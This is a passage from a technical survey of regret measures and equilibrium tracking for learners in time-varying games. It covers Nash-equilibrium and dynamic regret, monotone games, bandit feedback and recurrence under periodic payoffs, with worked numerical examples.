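Nash-equilibrium regret compares this total with the value of the summed game. Adding T/2 copies of each matrix gives rows (T, −T) and (0, 0). The x-player pays 0 if it lays tails, and the y-player cannot lose if it lays heads, so the value is 0. The Nash-equilibrium regret is therefore T/2, or 5,000 when T = 10,000, although neither player made a mistake in any round. The two individual regrets, the dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret and the cumulative duality gap are all zero.

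In the summed game, losses in one phase can offset gains in the other. If the x-player always plays tails and the y-player always plays heads, the y-player loses 1 per round in the first phase and wins it back in the second. A y-player that knew the current round's matrix and its opponent's strategy would not accept the early losses.

### Why a learner cannot satisfy every measure

Rivera Cardoso and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee that Nash-equilibrium regret and both individual regrets all grow more slowly than T. Their proof compares the two-phase game with a version in which every payoff in the second half is zero.

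1. The summed game has value 0 in both versions, so low Nash-equilibrium regret requires a total payment close to 0.
2. If the y-player's regret is also low, no fixed action could have earned it much more than 0.
3. Let L be the expected number of times the x-player lays heads in the first half, minus the expected number of times it lays tails. Always laying heads would have earned the y-player L in that half, and always laying tails would have earned it −L.
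4. If the second half pays nothing, L and −L must both be close to 0 or below, so the x-player must have laid heads and tails about equally often.
5. In the two-phase game, heads earns the y-player a further T/2. Then L + T/2 must be close to 0, so the x-player must have laid tails almost every time in the first half.

The two versions are identical until halfway, so the x-player cannot know which of these it needs to do. With T = 10,000, its best compromise is L = −2,500. In either version, a fixed action would then have earned the y-player 2,500, so the y-player's regret and the Nash-equilibrium regret add up to at least 2,500. This bound does not depend on the x-player's regret, so the other two measures conflict even without it.

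The obstacle is that the players don't know the payoffs in advance. If they knew the two-phase game was coming, the x-player could play tails and the y-player heads in every round. The total payment would be 0, and neither player could have done better with another fixed action, so all three regrets would be zero. The duality gap would still be 2 in every round of the first phase.

### One planner or two players

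Rivera Cardoso and colleagues defend their benchmark with examples in which one decision maker chooses both players' moves. One is online linear programming, which has applications in advertising auctions. The decision maker solves an optimisation problem whose data arrive over time. Lagrangian duality turns this problem into a zero-sum game in which the x-player makes the decisions and the y-player sets a penalty for breaking each constraint. The value of the summed game is then the best result possible in hindsight. If a constraint is a budget for the whole period, the decision maker can legitimately overspend early and save later, so the offsetting that makes the benchmark strange for two separate players is desirable here.

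They also cite generative adversarial networks, in which one person trains two neural networks against each other, but their guarantees don't cover the payoffs in such training.

One algorithm computes an equilibrium of the sum of all the games so far, with a regularizer to keep the strategies from changing abruptly, and assigns each player their strategy from that equilibrium. This keeps Nash-equilibrium regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors, but requires the entire payoff matrix after each round. If the algorithm receives only the payoff of the actions taken, the bound rises to about T^(5/6).

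The two-phase game shows how this hurts the y-player. Without the regularizer, the algorithm has both players play uniformly in the first phase. In the second, the x-player shifts gradually towards tails, and halfway through that phase it plays heads with probability 0.25. The y-player keeps playing uniformly, so the average payment is 0 in every round and the Nash-equilibrium regret is zero. But the y-player could have won 1 in each of the last 5,000 rounds, so its individual regret is 5,000. This doesn't matter to a planner that controls both players, but a y-player with its own interests would abandon the algorithm.

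Zhang and colleagues argue that an independent player naturally aims to reduce its own regret, so Nash-equilibrium regret makes sense only under central control. The two-phase game is a decisive objection to that measure for independent players, but it is no objection for a planner whose constraints apply to the total.

### Low regret far from equilibrium

Dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret solves the problem with the two-phase game, but it also adds up payments before making any comparison, so paying too much in one round can cancel paying too little in another. The sign-flipping game is an extreme case. If both players play heads in every round and T is even, the x-player pays 1 in odd rounds and wins 1 in even ones, for a total of 0.

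- Either fixed action would also have given each player a total of 0, so both individual regrets are 0.
- The value is 0 in every round, so the dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret is 0.
- In odd rounds the x-player could gain 2 by switching to tails, and in even rounds the y-player could. The duality gap is therefore 2 in every round.

With payoffs between −1 and 1, the duality gap cannot exceed 2. These players are therefore as far from equilibrium as this measure allows, yet neither has any regret. Low regret in a changing game does not guarantee play near equilibrium.

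Dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret can miss mistakes in a fixed game too. Suppose the x-player in Matching Pennies lays heads or tails with equal probability, while the y-player always lays heads. The expected payment in every round is 0, which is the value of the game, so the dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret is 0. But the x-player could have won 1 per round by always laying tails, so its individual regret after T rounds is T. The table gives the totals for these examples over 10,000 rounds.

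| Game and play | x-player's regret | y-player's regret | Nash-equilibrium regret | Dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret | Cumulative duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase, equilibrium in every round | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-phase, planner's algorithm | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Sign-flipping, both always heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Ordinary Matching Pennies, uniform against heads | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

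### When total regret falls below zero

In a fixed zero-sum game, the two players' regrets always add up to at least zero. If the game changes and both players play perfectly, the sum is at most zero.

Suppose that both players use equilibrium strategies in every round, so that the x-player loses v_t in round t. Against the y-player's equilibrium strategy, the x-player would have lost at least v_t with any other strategy. It would therefore have lost at least Σ v_t in total with a fixed strategy, so its regret is zero or negative. The same reasoning applies to the y-player. Both regrets must be exactly zero in a fixed game, where their sum cannot be negative, but they can be far below zero when the game changes.

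In the earlier game, the x-player's losses of 0 and 1 swap rows every round, so playing either row throughout loses 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Perfect play loses nothing, which gives the x-player a regret of −5,000. Uniform play loses 0.5 per round, or 5,000 in total, which gives it zero regret. The y-player's regret is zero in both cases. In a fixed game, the players' average strategies would be at equilibrium if their regrets summed to zero, but here the regrets sum to zero under uniform play while the duality gap is 0.5 in every round.

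This also breaks the RVU argument that limits how much optimistic players move, because that argument requires the total regret to be at least zero. If the total can reach −5,000, the inequality allows a lot of movement.

Dynamic regret restores the lower limit if each player's comparison strategy in round t is its strategy in an equilibrium (x*_t, y*_t) of that round's game. When the two dynamic regrets are added, the payments cancel, and round t contributes

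x_t·A_t·y*_t − x*_t·A_t·y_t.

The first term is at least v_t, because the x-player loses at least v_t against an equilibrium strategy. The second is at most v_t, because the y-player wins at most v_t against an equilibrium strategy. The sum is therefore at least zero whatever the players do. In the game with swapping rows, it is 0 for perfect play and 5,000 for uniform play.

Anagnostides and colleagues extended this observation, which they credit to Zhang and colleagues, to approximate equilibria. If neither player could gain more than ε_t by deviating from the comparison pair in round t, the two dynamic regrets add up to at least −2·Σε_t. With ε_t = 0.001 over 10,000 rounds, their sum is at least −20. This helps because a tiny change in payoffs can move the exact equilibrium a long way, even though the old strategies remain almost as good as the new ones.

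The lower limit alone does not put players near equilibrium, because the conclusion also depends on how they learn. For example, when both players always lay heads in the sign-flipping game, their dynamic regret against the uniform equilibrium is zero. With dynamic regret, the RVU inequality gives an upper limit that grows with changes in the payoffs and the equilibrium, and falls as the players move more. Since the sum of the players' regrets is at least zero, optimistic players cannot move much unless the game does. A player that follows optimistic gradient descent and hardly moves must be close to its best response, because otherwise its rewards would push it elsewhere. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that nearly all rounds are close to equilibrium if the game changes slowly enough. This result does not apply to the players who always lay heads, because they ignore their rewards.

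### The limits of dynamic regret

No learner can keep its dynamic regret against the best response below the order of T if the payoffs may change arbitrarily. *Tracking Slowly Moving Clairvoyant* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proves this for a single learner whose losses are chosen by a coin flip. The same idea works in a game where the y-player's choices don't affect the payoffs and a coin flip decides, in each round, which of the x-player's two rows wins 1 and which loses 1.

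The x-player chooses before the flip, so its average payoff is 0 whatever method it uses. The best response wins 1 every round. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected dynamic regret is therefore 10,000, and at least one sequence of flips must produce at least that much. Individual regret is much smaller because the better of the two fixed rows wins only about 80 in total, due to chance imbalance.

The same limit applies to dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret and the cumulative duality gap, because the value of each round is −1 and the x-player's average loss is 0. A preprint by Roy and colleagues claimed a bound of about √T on a similar measure for any sequence of games. Zhang and colleagues dispute this claim using games in which the y-player's actions don't affect the payoffs.

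Useful guarantees must therefore depend on the amount of change. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, laid the foundation for one approach, which limits the movement of the comparison strategy. Let C be the total distance that this strategy moves. His result for gradient descent, as Zhang, Lu and Zhou restate it, gives a dynamic regret of at most

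7D²/(4η) + D·C/η + η·T·G²/2,

where D is the greatest distance between two strategies and G the greatest length of a loss vector. With two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, both are √2. With T = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the bound is 450 against a fixed strategy, and each complete switch from one action to the other adds 200. After 98 switches the bound exceeds 20,000, the most that a player could possibly lose by comparison, and it no longer guarantees anything.

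A rule can have low individual regret and still adapt badly to a single switch. Suppose that heads pays 1 and tails 0 for 5,000 rounds, and then the payoffs swap for another 5,000. Multiplicative weights has built up a lead of 5,000 for heads by then, and it favours heads until that lead runs out at the end of the game. It earns about 5,000, as either fixed action would, so its individual regret is close to zero, but a player that switched at the right moment would earn 10,000. Gradient descent with η = 0.01 moves from heads to tails in 200 rounds and loses only about 100, because it discards any update that would take it past the edge of the strategy space. *On the Dynamic Regret of Following the Regularized Leader* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the growing total of past rewards, and corrects it by pruning the total when necessary.

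Zhang, Lu and Zhou proved that the best possible order for such a bound is √(T·(1 + C)). Gradient descent with a step size of order 1/√T has a bound of order √T·(1 + C). At T = 10,000 and C = 99, these are 1,000 and 10,000. If C were known, a learner could reach the lower figure by using larger steps for a faster-moving comparison. Their method does not need C. It runs several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the last, and gives more weight to those that have done well. Eight copies are enough for 10,000 rounds.

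Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, limit the change in the losses instead. They take the largest change in any choice's loss between each round and the next, add these up, and call the limit on the total the variation budget, B. Unlike V_T, this total does not square the changes. If B grows in proportion to T, as it does in the coin-flip game, every method has regret of order T against the best choice in each round. If B grows more slowly than T, a learner can do better by restarting an ordinary low-regret algorithm at regular intervals.

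Restarting every Δ rounds gives a bound with two parts. The algorithm pays its usual regret in each block, and the best fixed choice within a block falls short of the best changing one by an amount that adds up to at most 2·Δ·B. If the algorithm's regret over Δ rounds is √Δ, the total is at most about

(T/Δ)·√Δ + 2·Δ·B.

Over T = 10,000 rounds, with losses that change by at most B = 10 in total, restarting every 40 rounds gives a regret bound of 1,581 + 800 = 2,381. Longer blocks shrink the first term, which comes from restarting, but increase the second, which comes from losses changing within a block. With the best block length, the bound grows as B^(1/3)·T^(2/3), and Besbes and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate when learners see only noisy gradients.

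Dynamic regret can be hard to control even if the payoffs never change. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that in a fixed zero-sum game, both players can keep their dynamic regret, measured against the best response in each round, to order √T by using a family of rules that includes optimistic gradient descent. They also showed that in general-sum games, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of computing equilibria, no efficient algorithm can make the players' total dynamic regret grow more slowly than T. If one did, there would be a round in which no player could gain much by deviating, so the algorithm would have found an approximate Nash equilibrium.

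## Following an equilibrium that moves

Players can stay close to a moving equilibrium if every game in the sequence pulls them towards its own equilibrium. How close they stay depends on how fast the equilibrium moves, how strong the pull is and how good the feedback is. Low regret alone does not keep players near equilibrium.

### Games that pull play towards one point

Many games have continuous strategies, such as a bid, a price or a transmission power. A player's payoff gradient is the rate at which its payoff would change if it altered its own strategy slightly while the others stayed put. (In a matrix game, this is the reward vector.) Let z stand for the strategies of all players together and v(z) for all their payoff gradients. The game is strongly monotone if there is a number μ > 0 such that, for every pair z and z′,

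(v(z′) − v(z))·(z′ − z) ≤ −μ·‖z′ − z‖².

Suppose z is an equilibrium where all the gradients are zero. At any other point z′, the gradients push the players towards z with a strength of at least μ times their distance from it. There cannot be a second equilibrium, because the gradients there would push the players towards z. A game is strictly monotone if the left side is negative whenever z and z′ differ, and monotone if it is never positive.

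The one-number form of Matching Pennies is monotone but not strongly monotone. The x-player pays the y-player x·y, so the payoff gradients are −y for the x-player and x for the y-player. If x changes by a and y by b, the left side of the monotonicity inequality is −b·a + a·b = 0. If each player also pays the other a quarter of the square of its own number, the x-player's net payment becomes x·y + x²/4 − y²/4. The left side is then −(a² + b²)/2, so the game is strongly monotone with μ = 1/2.

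The extra term turns the outward spiral into an inward one. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent-ascent multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.95² + 0.1² = 0.9125 each round, compared with 1.01 in the plain game. After 100 rounds, players who started at distance 1 are at distance 0.01 instead of 1.64.

The Kelly auction is a more practical case. *Multiagent Online Learning in Time-Varying Games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2023), the published version of their 2018 paper, uses it as an example of a monotone game. Each bidder pays its bid and receives a share of a resource, such as advertising time on a website, in proportion to its bid. If two bidders each value the whole resource at g, each bids g/4 at equilibrium. If more visitors raise g from 8 to 10, the equilibrium bid rises from 2 to 2.5.

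### Chasing a target

One player chooses x and receives payoff −(x − θ)²/2, where the target θ moves by a distance d each round. The payoff gradient is θ − x, so a gradient step of size η closes a fraction η of the gap between x and θ. The player settles into a constant lag L behind the target, where it closes ηL each round while the target moves d, so L = d/η. With η = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the lag is 0.1.

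Larger steps shorten the lag, but they also make the player react more to errors in its feedback. If each gradient carries a random error with mean zero and variance 1, the errors add η/(2 − η) to the average squared distance. For d = 0.01, the averages per round are:

| Step size η | Squared lag | Added by noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.026 | 0.066 |
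| 0.07 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.0001 |

The player's error depends on how the target moves as well as how far it goes. A target that moves 0.01 per round travels 100 in 10,000 rounds, and a player with η = 0.1 accumulates a total squared error of about 626. If the target instead covers the same distance in 100 jumps of size 1, one every 100 rounds, the squared distances after each jump are 1, 0.81, 0.66 and so on, which add up to 5.26. The total squared error is then about 1,053, half of it from noise. A guarantee that depends only on the total distance must be large enough to cover the jumps.

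Step sizes that shrink quickly work poorly when the target keeps moving. With η = 1/t in round t, the player's strategy is the average of all the targets so far. This averages out the noise if the target settles down, but if the target moves from 0 at 0.01 per round, then after 10,000 rounds it has reached 100 and the player is only at about 50.

### Payoffs that settle

Duvocelle and colleagues prove a result for each of these situations. Their players use mirror descent, a family of rules in which each player takes a gradient step from its current strategy, with a chosen notion of distance limiting how far it moves. Ordinary squared distance gives gradient descent, and another choice gives multiplicative weights. There may be more than two players, their interests need not be opposed, and their gradients may be noisy.

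Suppose the games converge to a strictly monotone limit. Let R_t be the largest difference between the payoff gradients in round t and those in the limit. Play converges to the limit's equilibrium with probability 1 if the step sizes η_t satisfy three conditions:

- The sum of η_t is infinite, so that the players can recover from any starting point.
- The sum of η_t·R_t is finite, which limits the total push from the changing payoffs.
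- The sum of η_t² is finite, which limits the effect of noise with bounded variance.

With η_t = 1/t and R_t = 1/√t, the first sum is about 9.8 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing, while the second never exceeds 2.62 and the third never exceeds 1.65. If R_t shrinks like 1/t^r, step sizes of order 1/t^p work when p is at most 1 and greater than both 1/2 and 1 − r. Since p = 1 works for any positive r, players can use it without knowing how fast the game is settling.

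The proof is based on the distance to the limit's equilibrium. In each round the pull reduces this distance, while noise and the remaining payoff changes may increase it. The last two conditions keep the total increase finite, so the distance converges to some value. That value must be zero, because otherwise the pull would stay above a fixed minimum and steps with an infinite sum would reduce the distance without end. The proof does not apply to a game that settles to ordinary Matching Pennies, which lacks this pull. For zero-sum games of that kind, Duvocelle and colleagues prove only that the average strategies converge, with each round weighted by its step size.

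The published version also lets players choose their own step sizes, provided these shrink at comparable rates. If one player's steps shrink much faster than everyone else's, the others are in effect learning against a fixed opponent.

### Payoffs that keep changing

If the games never settle, there is no fixed equilibrium to converge to, so the question is whether players can follow the equilibrium as it moves. Duvocelle and colleagues bound the tracking error, measured as the sum of squared distances between the players' actions and each round's equilibrium, when every game is strongly monotone with the same constant μ. The bound depends on the equilibrium path length P_T, the total distance that the equilibrium moves.

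Their proof divides the T rounds into blocks of Δ rounds and compares the players in each block with the equilibrium of its first round. Strong monotonicity makes this possible, because it bounds the squared distance from equilibrium by the gain, to first order, from switching to equilibrium strategies. That gain is the kind of quantity that regret bounds control. Leaving out constants, and with a fixed step size η for simplicity, the total squared error is at most

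T/(Δ·η) + η·T + Δ·P_T.

The three terms come from learning afresh in each block, from the size and noise of the gradients, and from the equilibrium's movement within blocks. For a million rounds and a path length of 1,000, the best choices are a step size of η = 0.1 and a block length of Δ = 100, which make each term 100,000. Besbes and colleagues' method for a single learner restarts at the end of each block, but here the players never restart and the blocks are used only in the proof.

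If P_T grows like T^r, steps of order 1/t^((1−r)/3) give a total error of order T^((2+r)/3), so the average error per round shrinks to zero for any r below 1. Choosing these steps requires an estimate of r. Players without one can use steps of order 1/log t. The average error then still shrinks to zero for any r below 1, but only at a rate of about 1/log T.

The theorem excludes multiplicative weights because the distance that algorithm uses has no upper limit. A player that plays heads with probability 10⁻²⁰ is at a distance of about 46 from always playing heads, and the distance grows as the probability shrinks. Restarting the algorithm at intervals solves this problem, as does switching to a form of follow-the-regularized-leader.

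It is unclear whether T^((2+r)/3) is the best possible rate. A single learner with strongly concave payoffs, whose target corresponds to the equilibrium, can achieve T^((1+r)/2), and Duvocelle and colleagues leave open whether several players can match this. The example with 100 jumps is consistent with the faster rate. Its error of 1,053 is close to √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000, whereas the slower rate would allow about 2,150.

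One obstacle is that payoffs can be a poor guide to distance from equilibrium when there are several players. Suppose two players choose numbers a and b and receive −a²/2 − 0.8·a·b and −b²/2 − 0.8·a·b. The game is strongly monotone with μ = 0.2, and its equilibrium is (0, 0). At (1, −1), which is 1.41 from equilibrium, each player receives −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 but would receive 0 if it alone switched to its equilibrium strategy. A single learner can never earn more than it would at its target, so a small shortfall in payoff guarantees that it is close to the target.

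### Learning from payoffs alone

In Duvocelle and colleagues' analysis of bandit feedback, players estimate their gradients by randomly shifting their strategies. A player shifts up or down by a small amount δ, divides the resulting payoff by δ, and reverses the sign if it shifted down.

If the payoff is −(x − 1)²/2, the true gradient at x = 0 is 1. With δ = 0.1, shifting up gives a payoff of −0.405 and an estimate of −4.05, while shifting down gives a payoff of −0.605 and an estimate of 6.05. The estimates average to 1, but each is off by about 5. Halving δ changes them to −9.03 and 11.03. A smaller δ therefore makes the estimates noisier, while a larger one moves the player further from its intended strategy and, for some non-quadratic payoffs, biases the estimate.

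To converge to a limit, players can use η_t = 1/t and let δ shrink like t^(−1/4), which brings it to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds. To track a moving equilibrium, they need larger steps and a slower decline in δ, and the total error is of order T^((4+r)/5). The table ignores constants and shows how quickly the average squared error falls in each case. The last row gives the single learner's regret, which bounds the learner's squared distance from the target, up to a constant, when payoffs are strongly concave.

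| Players and feedback | Order of total error | Average over a million rounds, r = 0 | Average over a million rounds, r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several players, noisy gradients | T^((2+r)/3) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Several players, payoffs only | T^((4+r)/5) | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Single learner, noisy gradients | T^((1+r)/2) | 0.001 | 0.03 |

### Exact feedback and repeated games

Without noise, players have no reason to shrink their steps. In the modified Matching Pennies game, a step size of 0.1 multiplies the distance to equilibrium by 0.955 each round. If the equilibrium moves by at most 0.01 per round, players who start on it are never more than 0.01/0.045 ≈ 0.22 away from it. Their total squared error depends on the sum of the squared movements, so many small movements add much less error than a few large ones covering the same total distance.

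Anagnostides and colleagues prove a related result for optimistic gradient descent in two-player zero-sum games. The payoff must be strongly convex in the x-player's strategy and strongly concave in the y-player's, which makes the game strongly monotone. The players face a series of games and play each one for at least 2/(η·μ) rounds. For the modified Matching Pennies game, the theorem sets η at about 0.11, so 36 rounds are enough. The sum of the squared equilibrium gaps, where a round's gap is the larger of the two players' possible gains from deviating, is then at most of order

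1 + (sum of squared equilibrium movements) + (sum of squared changes in the payoff gradients).

Without strong convexity and concavity, the corresponding bound contains the sum of the equilibrium's movements instead of the sum of their squares. If the equilibrium moves by 0.01 after each of 1,000 games, the movements add up to 10 but their squares to only 0.1. If it moves by 1 each time, the two sums are equal.

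The improvement comes from a lower bound on the players' total regret. In a fixed zero-sum game this total is never negative, and with strong convexity and concavity it is at least μ/2 times the sum over rounds of the squared distance from equilibrium. Any two low-regret players must therefore come close to equilibrium in such a game, whatever rules they use. If their total regret is at most 2√T and μ is 1/2, they come within 0.1 of equilibrium at least once in about 640,000 rounds.

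Players can create this structure in a game that lacks it by adding a small quadratic penalty. The penalty may move the equilibrium slightly, and if it is weak, each game must be repeated many times. With μ = 0.01 in the one-number game, each game must last about 1,600 rounds.

Anagnostides and colleagues also point to improved guarantees for strongly monotone games in a concurrent paper, *Fast Rates in Time-Varying Strongly Monotone Games* (Yan, Zhao and Zhou, 2023).

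### Arrivals, departures and shared limits

When players join or leave, the equilibrium jumps. Suppose a third bidder joins the auction in which two bidders value the resource at 8 and bid 2 each. In the new equilibrium, all three bid 1.78, so the equilibrium has moved by 1.8 if the newcomer's bid starts at zero. If a bidder arrives or leaves every 100 rounds, P_T grows in proportion to T, and the tracking theorem no longer guarantees that the average error goes to zero. The jump example suggests that the error instead levels off at about 0.05 per round from the jumps, plus the effect of noise. For the average to shrink to zero, arrivals and departures must become rarer over time.

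Duvocelle and colleagues treat an absent player as one whose payoff is always zero, which also creates a technical problem. The absent player then has no reason to prefer any strategy, so the game cannot be strongly monotone. Giving the absent player a payoff of −μ·x²/2 would fix this, because its strategy would then return to zero. This would not affect the other players, whose payoffs do not depend on that strategy.

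Players may also share a limit, such as the capacity of a network, that changes from round to round. In *Online Game with Time-Varying Coupled Inequality Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2023), each player keeps its own estimate of a penalty for exceeding the limit and averages it with its neighbours' estimates. Over T rounds, each player's regret is then of an order just above √T, and the total violation of the limit is of order T^(3/4), which is 1,000 when T is 10,000. If the games converge to a strongly monotone game, play converges to an equilibrium of that game.

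Their measure of violation adds up the amounts over and under the limit across all rounds, then counts a negative total as zero, so spare capacity in one round can cancel an excess in another. Players who exceed the limit by 1 in odd rounds and stay 1 below it in even rounds have a total violation of zero. This is reasonable for a monthly budget but not for a power line that fails when overloaded.

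### Games with several equilibria

In a potential game, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its strategy. For example, when two drivers choose which side of the road to drive on, their common payoff is the potential. When each player follows the gradient of its own payoff, the players together perform gradient ascent on the potential.

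Anagnostides and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent is enough when the hill changes shape. Each round of play raises the current potential by at least some constant times the squared equilibrium gap. The total climb cannot exceed the height of the hill plus whatever the changes in the game take away. The sum of squared gaps is therefore at most of order

Φ_max + Σ max over z of (Φ_t(z) − Φ_{t+1}(z)),

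where Φ_t is the potential in round t and Φ_max is the largest size it can have. Only reductions in the potential add to the bound. If the drivers' payoff for agreeing rises from 1 to 2, the sum does not change, because the potential falls nowhere. If it drops back to 1, the sum grows by 1. A payoff that alternated between the two in successive rounds would add about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, and the bound would no longer shrink relative to T.

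This guarantee keeps players near some equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. If the payoff for both driving on the right became 3 while the payoff for both driving on the left remained 1, two drivers already on the left would stay there with a gap of zero.

General-sum games generally have no potential function, and the earlier hardness result for total dynamic regret holds even for two players in a fixed game. One way around this is to limit how many times each player's comparison strategy can switch. With no switches, this is ordinary individual regret. Anagnostides and colleagues use a version of the RVU argument to obtain faster rates when the number of switches is small.

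Another way is to aim for correlated equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues add a mediator that chooses a probability distribution over joint actions and recommends actions drawn from it. The players choose how to deviate from the recommendations, and the mediator tries to minimise what they gain. For example, if the mediator always tells one driver to go left and the other to go right, each gains 1 by disobeying, but neither gains if it tells both to go left. The mediator and the players are playing a zero-sum game, so the methods for such games apply.

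When the mediator and the players all use optimistic gradient descent, the sum of squared gaps is of order 1 + V_CE + V_T. V_CE is the distance moved by the sequence of correlated equilibria that moves least, and V_T here covers all the players' payoffs. The mediator is compared with a strategy that changes over time, but the players need low regret only against fixed deviations. Each player still learns only about its own payoffs, though the method adds a mediator whom everyone must consult. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that such guarantees are impossible without one.

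### Payoffs with several peaks

All these results assume that each player's payoff has no separate local peaks in its own strategy. Hallak (2026), in *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization*, drops this assumption and aims only for first-order equilibria, where no player can gain by a small change of strategy. A much better strategy may exist further away. Hallak measures the distance from this goal by a residual, the length of the step a gradient update would take, divided by η.

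Earlier work often averaged the most recent losses before computing the residual. Hallak shows why this fails, using the example of losses that alternate between x and −x, where the player chooses x between −1 and 1. The average over any even number of consecutive rounds is zero, so a player that stays at 0 appears to be playing perfectly. But the best choice in each round would have gained 1, so the player falls 10,000 behind over 10,000 rounds. Hallak therefore computes the residual from each round's own loss.

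For a single learner, this total residual is at most of order V, the total change in the loss gradients, plus a term for inexact solutions. To achieve this bound, the learner must repeat its update within each round until the residual is small. With only one update per round, the bound over T rounds is of order √(T·(1 + V)). For T = 10,000 and V = 100, the two bounds are roughly 100 and 1,000.

Hallak then applies these bounds to a fixed game, where each player's payoffs change only because the others move. Assuming that the total movement of play grows no faster than T^α, play in at least one round is within order K·T^(α−1) of a first-order equilibrium if the K players repeat their updates, and within order K·T^((α−1)/2) if they update once.

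For players who update once per round, that assumption is stronger than the conclusion. Each player's residual is the distance it moves divided by η, so if the total movement is at most of order T^α, the total residual is too. The smallest residual in any round is then at most of order T^(α−1), which is below the theorem's bound.

In Hallak's model, however, the assumption about movement can be proved. Each player's loss consists of a function H, the same for everyone, and a term that depends only on that player's own strategy, so the game is a potential game. If η is small enough, every joint update lowers the potential loss by at least a constant times the squared residual. Since that loss is bounded, the squared residuals have a finite sum and total movement is at most of order √T. The smallest residual is then of order 1/√T, with a single update per round.

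Hallak also simulates a market with one large producer and five small ones, whose objectives remain stable over time. Each producer earns revenue on its own output, so the producers have no common function H and the market doesn't fit the model. The simulation illustrates how such players can behave, but neither Hallak's theorem nor the potential argument covers it.

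## Cycling and resonance when payoffs repeat periodically

Matching Pennies lacks the strong monotonicity that would pull players toward its equilibrium, so players who follow the plain learning rules circle it. If the payoffs also repeat periodically, the outcome depends on whether the equilibrium moves and on the relative speeds of the players' cycle and the payoff cycle.

The clearest results concern continuous time, where gradient descent-ascent has no outward drift. In the one-number game, let the x-player pay a(t)·x·y at time t. The players then follow

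x′ = −a(t)·y and y′ = a(t)·x,

where a prime stands for a rate of change.

### Conserved quantities and recurrence

The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x·x′ + 2y·y′ = −2a·x·y + 2a·x·y = 0, so players stay at their starting distance. The payoff a(t) only sets how fast and in which direction they circle the equilibrium. If a(t) is always 1, they complete a circle every 2π ≈ 6.28 units of time.

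Multiplicative weights conserves a different quantity. If the players in Matching Pennies play heads with probabilities p and q, the product p·(1 − p)·q·(1 − q) stays constant. Starting from (0.6, 0.7), it is 0.24 × 0.21 = 0.0504. When p is 0.5, q must be 0.72 or 0.28, because 0.25 × 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.0504. Neither probability can reach 0 or 1, because the product would then be zero. Follow-the-regularized-leader conserves a similar quantity in zero-sum games, whatever the regularizer. *Hamiltonian of polymatrix zero-sum games* (2025) links this quantity to the equations of frictionless mechanics, with strategies corresponding to position and accumulated payoffs to momentum.

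With two actions each, the conserved quantity keeps the players on a closed curve. With more actions or players, paths need not close, but they can still return repeatedly near their starting points, a weaker property called Poincaré recurrence. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved this for fixed zero-sum games. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) gives the two conditions in Poincaré's theorem, that the motion preserves volume and that every path stays bounded.

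A drop of ink with area 0.01 in a dish of area 1 illustrates why these are enough. The liquid moves by the same rule every second, and the drop may change shape but not area. The regions it covers at 101 successive seconds have a total area of 1.01, so at least two must overlap. If the regions at seconds 40 and 90 overlap, running the motion backwards for 40 seconds shows that the drop also overlaps its starting region after 50 seconds.

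Learning in games preserves the volume of a set of starting points as they move, because the rewards of a player's actions do not depend on that player's own strategy. A player's position therefore cannot speed up or slow down its own movement. For follow-the-regularized-leader, this holds when we measure position by accumulated payoffs. The conserved quantity keeps the paths within bounds.

Recurrence rules out steady progress, because any continuous measure of how well the players are doing must return close to its initial value whenever play does. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) describes how recurrence results for two-player zero-sum games were extended to harmonic games, a much broader class, and then shows that even the slightest random noise destroys recurrence. With noise, play takes a finite time on average to come arbitrarily close to the edge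 of the strategy space, but an infinite time on average to return.

### Periodic payoffs with a fixed equilibrium

The ink argument needs the rule of motion to stay the same over time, but changing payoffs change the rule. Fiez and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at play only once per period. If the payoffs repeat every 24 hours, the movement from one midnight to the next follows the same rule every day, so the midnight positions are recurrent, and so is play as a whole. This holds for gradient descent-ascent with unconstrained strategies, for follow-the-regularized-leader over probabilities, and for networks of players who each play matrix games against their neighbours. In every case, the game must have an equilibrium that stays the same at all times, and in games over probabilities that equilibrium must give every action positive probability.

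Recurrence can fail if either the period or the fixed equilibrium is missing. Fiez and colleagues show this with simple examples:

- **No period.** Let the payoff a(t) be 1/t², starting at time 2. The equilibrium is always (0, 0), but the payoffs shrink so fast that the players turn through only 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, in total. From (1, 0) they approach (0.88, 0.48) and never return.
- **No fixed equilibrium.** Suppose one player never moves, and the other gains by raising its number for one unit of time, then by lowering it for two. Its number goes up by 1 and down by 2, so it falls by 1 every period.

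### Average strategies and average payoffs

In a fixed game, average strategies approach equilibrium because each average is a bounded change divided by the time elapsed. If a(t) varies, this argument applies only to the averages of a(t)·x and a(t)·y, which weight each strategy by the payoff at that moment, and the unweighted averages can converge to a different point.

In the sign-flipping game, for example, suppose a(t) alternates between 1 and −1, each for one unit of time, and the players start at (1, 0). Their strategies repeatedly rotate forward one radian and then back. The average strategies approach (0.84, 0.46), although the equilibrium is always (0, 0).

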